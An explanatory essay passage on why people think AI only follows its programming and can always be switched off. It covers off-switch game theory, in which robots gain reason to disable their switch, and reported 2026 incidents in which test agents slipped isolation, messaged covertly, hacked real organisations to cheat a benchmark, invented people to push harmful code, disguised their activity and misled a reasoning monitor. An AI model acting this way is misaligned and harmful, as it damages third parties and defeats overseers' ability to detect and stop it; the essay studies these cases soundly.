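Premise 3 is harder to settle. According to *AI and Consciousness*, AI may be unable to become conscious in the near term, but this is not obvious. In 2017 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, the main advocate of what is probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, argued with two colleagues that a few straightforward changes could make a self-driving car conscious. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* is more doubtful that AI could be conscious, and describes psychological biases that can lead people to overestimate the chance.

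The public is divided too. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, runs a survey of US adults called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which covers the 2021 and 2023 surveys, reports that 18.8% of respondents thought some existing AI was sentient, meaning able to feel. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the results of the next survey, which questioned 1,099 people in November and December 2024.

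| Question, late 2024 | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do sentient robots or AIs exist now? | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| Are sentient robots or AIs possible? | 35% | 25% | 40% |

Fewer than half of Americans said that no machine can feel today, and only a quarter said that none ever could. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another AIMS survey in 2025 but gives no results from it.

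AIMS also asked people to rate large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, from 0 to 100. The average was 42.8 for having their own motivations and 44.1 for seeking power. Those scores are middling, but high for something that fewer than one person in five called sentient. Even if everyone who believed in sentient AI gave the maximum of 100 for motivations, the rest must have averaged about 30, assuming the same mix of people answered both questions. Many Americans, it seems, will grant a machine some motivation without being convinced that it feels, which is roughly what premise 2 denies.

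*Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), a study by Colombatto and Fleming, found that most of its American participants attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* adds that people who used such tools more often attributed more of it. This is compatible with the AIMS results, because someone who thinks ChatGPT might have a little experience would count as attributing some consciousness to it, and could still say in AIMS that she isn't sure sentient AI exists. The researchers also concluded that most people don't understand consciousness as a neuroscientist or psychologist would.

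*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which a chatbot's expressions of emotion and reflections on itself did more to make it seem conscious than how much it seemed to know. Those traits have little to do with whether an AI might go rogue, since an agent copying passwords overnight might show neither.

### Whether seeing a mind makes people afraid

Pauketat, Shank and their colleagues tested this in four experiments with a total of 2,702 American adults. Each participant read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant". In one version, Corion was autonomous. It turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind instead. In another, it was sentient and felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Other participants read that Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient, and two of the experiments also combined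 the descriptions. Participants then rated Corion's mind and said how harmful they thought AI in general might be.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | increase | not tested |
| 2 | 256 | not tested | increase |
| 3 | 741 | increase | no clear change |
| 4 | 1,451 | increase | no clear change |

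Seeing a mind in AI does not by itself explain why people fear it. In the first two experiments, sentience raised ratings of Corion's mind by about 45 points out of 100, compared with about 28 for autonomy, yet only autonomy increased perceived harm in every experiment. Sentience also increased perceived harm in Experiment 2, and Pauketat and colleagues suggest that this may be because people saw the sentient Corion as more autonomous too.

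These effects were small. Autonomy added about half a point on a seven-point scale in Experiment 1, and in Experiment 4 it accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm. It also left support for banning advanced AI unchanged, even though people who saw more harm in AI did tend to favour bans. (The correlation between the two ranged from 0.45 to 0.58, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.)

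Surveys give weaker evidence. The 2024 AIMS researchers also put their questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants for the Corion experiments. On average, this group saw less mind in AI than the nationally representative sample (40.6 against 45.6 out of 100) and felt less threatened by it (4.5 against 4.7 out of 7). But the Prolific group was also more liberal and had more experience with AI, and the averages don't show whether the individuals who saw the most mind in AI felt the most threatened.

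## The argument that people can always switch the machine off

The off-switch argument is that people can always stop an AI system that acts against its makers, whatever it is programmed to do and whether or not it wants anything. People often can stop one. In the summer of 2026, for example, they shut down AI agents that had attacked real organisations. But they sometimes noticed only after days, and in one case after about seven months, so "always" is too strong.

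The simplest version of this argument is that someone can pull the plug. Other people say that AI can't do much harm because it has no body, that companies already filter what it says, or that the law will contain it.

Switching the machine off works only if somebody notices the problem in time. The manager who came back from holiday could stop the agent that had been approving payments with her password, but if the bills had been fake, she might never have recovered the money.

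Anyone trying to switch off an AI also has to stop every copy. Bengio points out that a single trained AI could run as hundreds of thousands of copies at once. If someone else has downloaded the model, switching off the developer's computers leaves that copy running.

Switching off a machine also stops the work it does, so the more a company depends on the machine, the longer it is likely to hesitate. For example, a company that dismissed its accounts staff years ago can still switch off the agent that pays its bills, but then the bills go unpaid.

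Finally, the system must not resist. In a 1951 radio talk, Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Whether a machine would allow this depends on its goals, and researchers have studied the question with a simple game.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action and a human who can switch the robot off. The robot can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling the switch. It can also propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or it can switch itself off. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

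Suppose the robot could delete a folder of old invoices. There is a 90% chance that deleting it would help the human, an outcome worth +10, and a 10% chance that she still needs the invoices, an outcome worth −20. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

If the robot deletes the folder at once, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it waits, and the person who can switch it off never makes a mistake, she allows the deletion when it would help and stops it when it would not. The expected value is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the robot waits. It has no reason to disable the switch, because she would press it only if deleting the folder were a bad idea.

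Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that waiting is the robot's best choice if the human always decides correctly and the robot thinks its action could be good or bad for her. This holds even if the robot is very confident that the action is good.

But people make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the deletion would help or harm her. The expected value of waiting is now 0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 20 = 9 − 11*e*. Waiting is better than acting only if this is more than 7, which requires *e* to be below 2/11, or about 18%.

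| How often the human is wrong | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 | 7 | wait |
| 10% | 7.9 | 7 | wait |
| 2/11 (about 18%) | 7 | 7 | either |
| 25% | 6.25 | 7 | act at once |

Sometimes a machine should ignore the person at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But the robot has to estimate how often people are wrong. If it estimates that the owner of the invoices errs 25% of the time when she actually errs 5% of the time, it will bypass her when it should wait.

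### A machine with a goal of its own

Now suppose the robot's only goal is to free up disk space, and it scores 10 for deleting the folder whether or not she needs the invoices. If it acts at once, it scores 10. If it waits for a faultless human, she allows the deletion 90% of the time, so its expected score is 9. Making her a better judge doesn't help, because she is judging what is good for her, which isn't the robot's goal. The switch can now only lower the robot's score, for the same reason that staying switched on helps with almost any task.

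Designers could try to make such a robot indifferent to whether its off switch is pressed. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems that suggest this is difficult. Agents that meet some harmless-seeming conditions will often try to prevent people from pressing the switch, or try to make them press it, even when they lose something by doing so.

A robot built to help her can behave just as badly if it is certain it knows what she wants. If it is sure the deletion is worth +10, waiting for her decision is worth 10 × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the chance that she makes a mistake, so even a small *e* makes it better to act at once. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people are imperfect judges, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is at least somewhat uncertain about what they want.

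This suggests that developers should build machines that are unsure of people's wishes. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes a machine less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. A robot that could find out another way might disable the switch first and then investigate.

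Even a machine with the right amount of uncertainty about what people want may not let them switch it off. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that it might not value learning what people want, or might misunderstand them. In one example, an AI assistant called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. Because the difference is so small, Rob does better to book without asking if a slightly bad phone line makes it mistake yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2% of the time.

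*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a robot that knows things the human doesn't. In one example, a woman asks an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows which operating system version her computer has, and only the assistant knows which versions its code works on. If the assistant always asks first, her best policy is to switch it off whenever she has the older version, even though the code would sometimes have worked. The assistant may therefore do better by sometimes going ahead without asking, even though both reason perfectly and want the same result. This is worrying because a very capable AI system might know a great deal that its supervisors do not.

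Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's models obviously makes them calculate expected values as Rob does. The game is a better guide to what developers should aim for than to how current AI agents behave.

### What AI agents did in 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's account of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

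The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The attack did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to join in, and one described the others' access to Hugging Face as "clearly unethical". Another reasoned that it should not harm a real company, but went ahead after another agent told it to.

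OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent sending messages and using the internet without permission. On 5 July, the security team opened an investigation into an outage that the agents had caused. It closed some of the gaps they had used and wiped their messages without realising how important these were. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in, OpenAI received the alert that led it to the full problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others.

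Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to analyse the incident, but limited their analysis to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. Across six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In one case Claude published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

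Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave it access. Anthropic argued in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were part of the exercise.

Anthropic (2026) later withdrew part of that explanation. It had found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It also searched more widely, through about 481 million records, and found no others as serious. Anthropic now thought that Claude had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and reckless in pursuing its task. When researchers replayed parts of the worst run with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model, Mythos 5, still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

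Another model had stopped by itself after identifying its target as real, which Anthropic found encouraging in July. In replays, however, the model usually carried on, so the first result may have been luck. Two newer models did better than Mythos 5, but they still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time in a simulated version of the exercise, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

The third set of incidents comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented people to press for the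 code's approval. The attempt failed because a human reviewer refused to approve it.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) involved such actions, compared with six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed. These figures don't measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had set an especially hard task, most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it had left for them.

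### What the incidents show about "always"

AI systems took actions that nobody had authorised, on real networks, and people often found out late.

| Who was testing | When the agents acted | When the testers noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July, at Hugging Face | 19 July |
| Anthropic | January, in the earliest case | August |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July |

Once AISI's security team received an alert, it ended every run within about an hour. Anthropic could not stop the run in the January incident because it found the incident months later, long after the run had ended.

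The evidence can also be read in a more reassuring way. All of these incidents happened in tests that asked a model to attack something, usually without the protections that customers get. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the company's models had internet access by mistake, while AISI had deliberately given its agents access. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly led agents to believe that they could not finish the task within the rules, although other agents misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI's agents did not break out of their isolated test computers.

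The companies were also willing to pause their work. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. It paused its riskier training for several weeks, though most of that training had resumed by the end of August, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, that OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks. Eight days later, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company acknowledged "significant cost and delays". A company with less money or a closer rival might not have paused.

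Both readings are fair. The incidents show that people can stop current AI agents and will sometimes give up a lot to do so. They also show that people can fail to notice a problem, or stop part of it without understanding it, as OpenAI did on 5 July.

None of the three organisations describes an agent trying to keep itself switched on, and Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its own incidents. The AISI case is less clear because the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when people publicly questioned its code.

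The AI researcher Nora Belrose made one of the best arguments for control in a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). She wrote that people can cut an AI's reasoning short, make it explain itself in ordinary language or return it to an earlier state, none of which they can do to another person. In the same discussion, Sam Marks agreed that developers have advantages and was optimistic about models not much smarter than people. He worried about far more capable systems operating in the world, where they would be hard to monitor. He also thought that rewarding a model for answers that look good might teach it to deceive the people judging them.

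The Hugging Face attack supports Belrose's view of what is possible. OpenAI could read its agents' reasoning, and it estimates that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But nobody had turned on such monitoring for those tests.

### Filters, bodies and laws

The same gap weakens the claim that companies already filter what AI says. Companies filter their public products, but testers often switch the filters off to see what a model can do, so the incidents are poor evidence that ordinary filters fail. OpenAI found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to break into computer systems during the test when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT.

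Anthropic's results were more mixed. The filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents the company examined closely, and the filters in its coding product would have blocked two of them. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Both companies also judged their safeguards after the event, when they knew what to look for.

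The claim that AI can't do much harm because it has no body is also mistaken, because a machine without hands can still use a computer and ask people to do things for it. The AISI agent sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run harmful code. Mythos 5 tried to find money to pay for a phone number so it could open an email account. When it couldn't get the money, it found an email provider that didn't require a phone number.

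Still, lacking a body limits AI systems. They depend on people to run power stations and replace broken computers, so even a hostile system would have a reason to keep those people alive. Bengio accepts that robots lag behind other kinds of AI, but expects them to improve, perhaps with help from AI systems that do AI research. He worries that if a system trying to preserve itself could control robots that did the physical work, it would no longer need people and could get rid of them so that nobody could switch it off.

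The law can punish a company for releasing a dangerous system or require it to keep a working off switch. Bengio doubts that this is enough, citing fossil fuel companies and the drug thalidomide as cases in which businesses pursued profit at the public's expense. Legislators usually close loopholes after companies have found them, and he fears they may not get many chances to do this with a machine that is better at finding loopholes than the best lawyers. New laws can also take years to pass, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only a few days.

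## Why the belief persists, and what changes it

In October 2025, about four in ten American adults agreed that generative AI can only do what people tell it to do. Researchers have repeatedly tested only one possible explanation for this belief by experiment, which is that people think machines are worse than humans at learning from mistakes. The other explanations rely on research into related subjects, such as blame, or on inference. Experiments show that warnings about AI can make people more worried, at least for a few minutes. Nobody appears to have tested whether people worry more once they know that programmers do not write a chatbot's rules.

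### Experience with ordinary software

Someone who has used calculators, spreadsheets and tax software for thirty years has good reason to think that programs follow fixed rules. The same sum always gives the same answer, and if the payroll program pays everyone twice, the cause turns out to be a typing mistake or a faulty line of code. From this she forms a mental model of how computers work, which she uses to predict what they will do. A chatbot runs on the same laptop, so she applies the same model to it.

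She has probably also used trained models for years without noticing that they were different. *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen* cites a survey in which 90% of people knew that voice assistants use AI, but only one in three connected AI with shopping sites, video streaming and social media. It also cites British research in which only 9% knew the term "machine learning". *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern among 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. Of these, 77% considered digital assistants to be AI and 47% said the same of recommendation systems, while 35% thought that wireless networks were AI.

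People who see a streaming service change its suggestions after every film could conclude that programs learn. But if they don't think of the service as AI, they may not conclude the same about AI.

In the Searchlight survey, older people were more likely to say that programmers wrote a chatbot's rules, which fits this explanation because they have spent longer with conventional software. But they may also have had less practice with chatbots or paid less attention to news about them. Experience can't fully explain the belief, because only 13% of Canadians in 1971 thought they had ever had direct contact with a computer, yet most already saw it as a calculator or an appliance.

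No experiment has tested the explanation directly, but one came fairly close. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) describes earlier research in which participants imagined working at a call centre and forecast how many calls would come in. They were more likely to rely on an algorithm after they had watched it improve over successive rounds. So people can revise what they expect of a program when they see it learn. But the researchers measured whether participants used the algorithm's forecasts, not whether they thought it could do something its makers had tried to prevent.

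### Reassurance from computer makers and teachers

If most Canadians in 1971 had never used a computer, they must have got their idea of computers from other people. Computer companies had a commercial reason to describe their machines as obedient, because a bank is unlikely to buy a machine it expects to disobey. Arthur Samuel, who argued in *Science* in 1960 that a machine has no will of its own, worked for IBM. That doesn't make him insincere, and he had thought harder about the question than most of his critics.

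Teachers had a different reason to say that computers do only what they are told. A student whose first program fails is tempted to blame the computer. If her teacher says it did exactly what she told it to do, she looks for her own mistake, and in a short hand-written program she will nearly always find one. The rule is useful for finding errors, but she may remember it long after she has stopped programming and apply it to machines whose behaviour nobody explicitly programmed.

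Even computer enthusiasts did not all offer the same reassurance. *Creative Computing* gave its readers a lesson of this kind in its 1976 survey, but an article in its anthology a year later attacked the idea that computers only do what they are told.

These cases show that people with authority told the public that computers follow orders, but we can only infer that the public believed it for that reason. The belief might have spread just as widely anyway, since most people would guess the same about a machine.

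Pollsters could test a modern version of this explanation cheaply. Eom and colleagues described generative AI to their respondents as "a tool" just before asking whether it can only do what humans tell it to do. If a pollster left that description out for a random half of a sample, the difference between the two halves' answers would show how much the reassuring word "tool" affects responses.

### The belief that machines learn less well than people

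Someone who thinks a program stays as its makers left it will not expect it to pick up a habit its makers didn't intend. Reich and colleagues tested whether people think of programs this way in seven studies with paid online participants. They wanted to explain algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human advice even when an algorithm's is more accurate.

One study asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well a human and an algorithm could learn and improve at the same job. They rated the human 5.78 and the algorithm 4.60 for recommending medical treatment, and the human 5.54 and the algorithm 4.69 for judging personality.

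In another study, 400 people read about either a psychologist or an algorithm that assessed personality for an online service. Some learned only that 80% of the assessments had been correct. Others read that accuracy had risen over the year from 60% to 70% to 80%. They all rated how well the psychologist or algorithm could learn from mistakes and how much they trusted it.

| What participants read about | Ability to learn from mistakes (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
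|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, 80% correct | 4.48 | 4.48 |
| Algorithm, improving to 80% | 5.87 | 5.00 |
| Psychologist, 80% correct | 5.76 | 4.96 |
| Psychologist, improving to 80% | 6.08 | 4.97 |

The improving record strongly affected what participants thought of the algorithm but had very little effect on what they thought of the psychologist. They apparently assumed that a psychologist learns, but needed evidence to believe that a program does.

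Reich and colleagues conclude that people assume algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. That is stronger than their figures support. An average of 4.48 is above the midpoint of a scale that runs from "not at all" to "very much", so the typical participant thought that an algorithm could learn a fair amount, only less than a person. Nader and colleagues' survey gives a similar impression. When they asked what AI can do and let people tick as many answers as they liked, 48% ticked "learn new things". (Leaving the box empty is not the same as denying it.)

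The belief is also easy to shift. In one study, 200 people could estimate the quality of a work of art themselves or leave the estimate to a program. When Reich and colleagues called the program an "algorithm", 43.6% used it, compared with 66.7% when they called it a "machine learning algorithm". Some participants may have thought the longer name sounded more modern, but *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five further studies, with 1,167 participants and tasks in finance or healthcare, in which people also made more use of algorithms with a "learning" label.

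Knowing how accurate a program was also mattered, and in the study with the clearest comparison it made a bigger difference than knowing that the program had learned. In that study, 300 people chose between a psychologist's assessment and an algorithm's. With no further details, 26.7% chose the algorithm. This rose to 50.5% when they knew that it was right 80% of the time, and to 66.3% when they also knew that it had improved.

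Participants who heard that the machine learned trusted it more, even though a machine that learns can acquire behaviour that nobody wrote, which is a reason to be less sure that it will stay within its makers' intentions. They were thinking about whether its advice would be accurate, and nothing in the studies prompted them to imagine it learning something unwelcome. Still, a campaigner who tries to correct the programming argument by explaining that AI learns may end up reassuring the audience.

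### Minds that plan but do not feel

The psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed in 2007 that people judge other minds on two scales, one for abilities such as planning and self-control and the other for feelings such as hunger, fear and pain. People rated a robot as having some ability to plan but hardly any capacity to feel, and rated a baby roughly the reverse. The way people attribute mental capacities to beings and machines, called mind perception, might therefore help explain the no-wants argument. Someone impressed by a chatbot's reasoning can still be sure it feels nothing, and if she thinks rebellion requires anger or ambition, she will see no danger.

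Nader and colleagues' respondents also distinguished between thinking and feeling. Of the 1,222 people, 51% said that AI can think logically and solve problems, while only 7% said that it can feel emotion.

But the survey also suggests that many people who don't think AI has feelings still think it could be dangerous. Of the people surveyed, 228 said that AI can take over the world, and only 87 said that it can feel. Even if all 87 were among the 228, the other 141 (62%) thought AI could take over but did not say that it can feel.

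The experiments with Corion, the imaginary assistant, test the explanation more directly and do not support it well. If people feel safe because machines lack feelings, reading about one that has them should frighten people, but describing Corion as sentient raised perceived harm less reliably than describing it as autonomous. However, the feeling described was pleasure at a breeze, and a machine that felt resentment might have produced a different result.

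The words people read about AI may matter more than their settled opinions of machine minds. Critics often complain that journalists encourage readers to imagine abilities that models lack by writing that they "think" and "decide". In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim by preparing two versions of published articles about either language models or recommendation systems. One version of each article attributed human characteristics to the system. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

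American participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages in one version or the other. Some questions were about loss of control, including whether people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 718 participants in these groups. The wording made no substantial difference to their views, and a statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that it has little or no immediate effect.

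That is evidence against the simple account that careless metaphors create the fear of rogue AI, or that plain language removes it. Such metaphors could still have a slower influence, since people read them for years and the experiment lasted less than an hour on average. Both versions also described the same systems and included the alarming fact that nobody fully understands them.

### Programming and free will

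Many people would say that a programmed machine cannot act on its own because its programmer made its choices for it. This view is as much about free will as about computers, and psychologists have studied when people attribute free will to robots.

Brown University (2014) reported on research in which volunteers judged imaginary wrongdoers, including an ordinary person, a cyborg with a mind able to make choices, an "akratic" person (one who fails to act on his own better judgement) and an entirely artificial robot. Volunteers blamed the ordinary person and the cyborg most, and the akratic person and the robot least. Whether they thought an agent could choose intentionally and was free from others' control best predicted whether they thought it had free will and deserved blame, while having a soul made little difference.

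The argument that AI can only do what it is programmed to do may feel convincing partly because it matches how people ordinarily decide who is responsible. People who think the programmer is in control don't hold a machine responsible for running its program. If a company's software overcharges a customer, she rightly blames the company.

Consciousness matters to these judgements too. *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, by Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, describes a study by the philosopher Joshua Shepherd about robots that look, talk and behave exactly like people. Some participants read that the robots had real feelings and thought consciously about what to do, while others read that they had no feelings or conscious thoughts. A robot named Sal finds a wallet and, depending on the story, steals it or gives it back. Participants tended to regard Sal as free and responsible for what he did if he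 was described as conscious, but as neither if he wasn't.

But Sal takes the wallet in both cases, so a participant could decide that the unconscious Sal did not steal it freely and still keep her own wallet out of his reach. The experiments show how people assign freedom and blame. We can only infer that people use the same reasoning to predict what a machine will do. Some people may well go from "the robot isn't to blame" to "the robot can't do it", since both seem to follow from the thought that somebody else is in charge. Researchers could test this by adding a question to Shepherd's experiment about how likely each robot would be to steal again if its makers had told it not to.

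### Fiction

Films like *The Terminator* might teach people that machines turn on their makers, or make the whole idea look silly. There are anecdotes for both effects. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* reports on focus groups about AI in healthcare. One participant said they had probably first met AI in films "like Arnold Schwarzenegger", and that this had made it seem "a fantasy world". A few of the people who rejected the extinction statement in 2023 blamed science fiction for the fear.

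The best figures on this question come from a survey by Nader and colleagues, who asked people whether entertainment media represent AI realistically and what they thought real AI could do. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in their results.

| Belief about real AI | Thought media portrayals realistic | Thought them unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Can take over the world | 24% of 455 people | 19% of 175 people |
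| Can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| Can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Optimistic about AI's future (of those who took a side) | 83% | 64% |

People who found the films realistic were somewhat more likely to think that AI can take over the world. They were also much more optimistic about AI, perhaps because films contain many helpful robots. When people said what they associated with AI in entertainment, they mentioned helpful robots most often (647 times) and killer robots second most often (527 times).

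The five-point difference in belief that AI could take over the world is weaker evidence than it looks. Nader and colleagues report that the relationship was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). But if the groups of 455 and 175 people held the same opinion, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in five. The published result may be stronger because it includes people who neither agreed nor disagreed that the portrayals were realistic. Only about 15% of them thought AI could take over, assuming that everyone answered both questions. They were therefore the least likely to expect a takeover, even less likely than those who considered the films fantasy.

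Where people got their information made no clear difference either. Those who said they learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it can take over the world.

Even a strong relationship would not show that films had changed anyone's mind, since someone may find *The Terminator* realistic because they already fear AI. Nader and colleagues did show clips from *Terminator 2* and other films to students and staff at their university, but they used the discussions to help write the survey and did not measure opinions before and after. They also collected their data in 2020, when few people had talked to a chatbot that could hold a conversation.

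The same survey gives some support to the idea that films make the danger look like fantasy. Among respondents who rated the *Terminator* films, 49% called their portrayal of AI unrealistic and 35% realistic, though many of those who called it unrealistic may have been objecting to time travel or metal skeletons. One focus-group participant thought doomsday was realistic but the films' version of it was wrong. He or she expected a machine "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another" to destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. Norbert Wiener described a milder version, in which a bottle factory ruins its owner by making too many bottles.

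### Reasons that come after the opinion

All these explanations assume that people first form an idea of how AI works and then judge the danger from it, but the opinion about danger may come first. Someone might feel that people like him don't worry about AI and, when asked for a reason, say that it only follows its programming. Rethink Priorities raised a similar possibility about the answers in its study of people who rejected the extinction statement.

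Some of the polling evidence in earlier sections fits this account. Many people gave inconsistent answers about how a chatbot works, which suggests that they had no settled theory behind their opinions. American liberals have also become much more worried since 2023 that AI could end humanity, while conservatives have hardly changed. The two groups follow different news and trust different institutions, so they may have heard different arguments and have different friends. A difference in their experience of the technology is unlikely to explain the gap, since they use the same chatbots.

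The evidence is weaker for a narrower version of the explanation, which is that people dismiss public warnings about AI because they don't identify with those giving them, who have mostly been technically minded men. If that were so, women should be less concerned than men, but Rethink Priorities found that women were more inclined to expect harm from AI and more supportive of a pause.

Researchers could test this with a simple experiment. They could show people the same warning from different messengers, such as a software engineer, a nurse and a local clergyman, and compare how many people reply that machines only follow orders. If the number varies with the messenger, what people know about computers can't fully explain the reply.

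### What warnings do

Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which warned among other things that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Less than an hour of reading these excerpts substantially changed the views readers expressed about AI, whereas changing the wording of the other articles from human to mechanical did not. Readers of the warnings also began to use more human terms when they described a chatbot.

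Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a much smaller intervention on many more people. In three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some people saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that writing quality would not differ between the groups.

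The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale, ratings rose by only 0.31 points, and the increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

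Hoes and Gilardi also tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation, and found no consistent sign that it does. In one experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the effect was borderline and did not appear when they repeated the test. Every group considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe, including those who had just read about catastrophe.

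The wording of the main question makes the result harder to interpret. Respondents rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this wording mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, and later added separate questions. People can also raise their rating of AI's power to cause a catastrophe while still thinking that a human would have to order it.

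Making people worry doesn't necessarily make them act, either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in an advocacy preprint, argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect human extinction with their own lives. They think messages about jobs, relationships and mental health work better. Their claim about extinction messages is consistent with polls in which about a quarter of voters expected AI to cause extinction but hardly any chose it as a top issue. It also doesn't conflict with Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants only had to answer questions. But someone persuaded by a message about jobs may still believe that a machine does only what it is programmed to do, because a machine that follows its programming can replace workers as easily as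 one that doesn't, and perhaps more easily.

### An evening at Harvard

A smaller study centred on a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

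In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report how likely audience members thought it was that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

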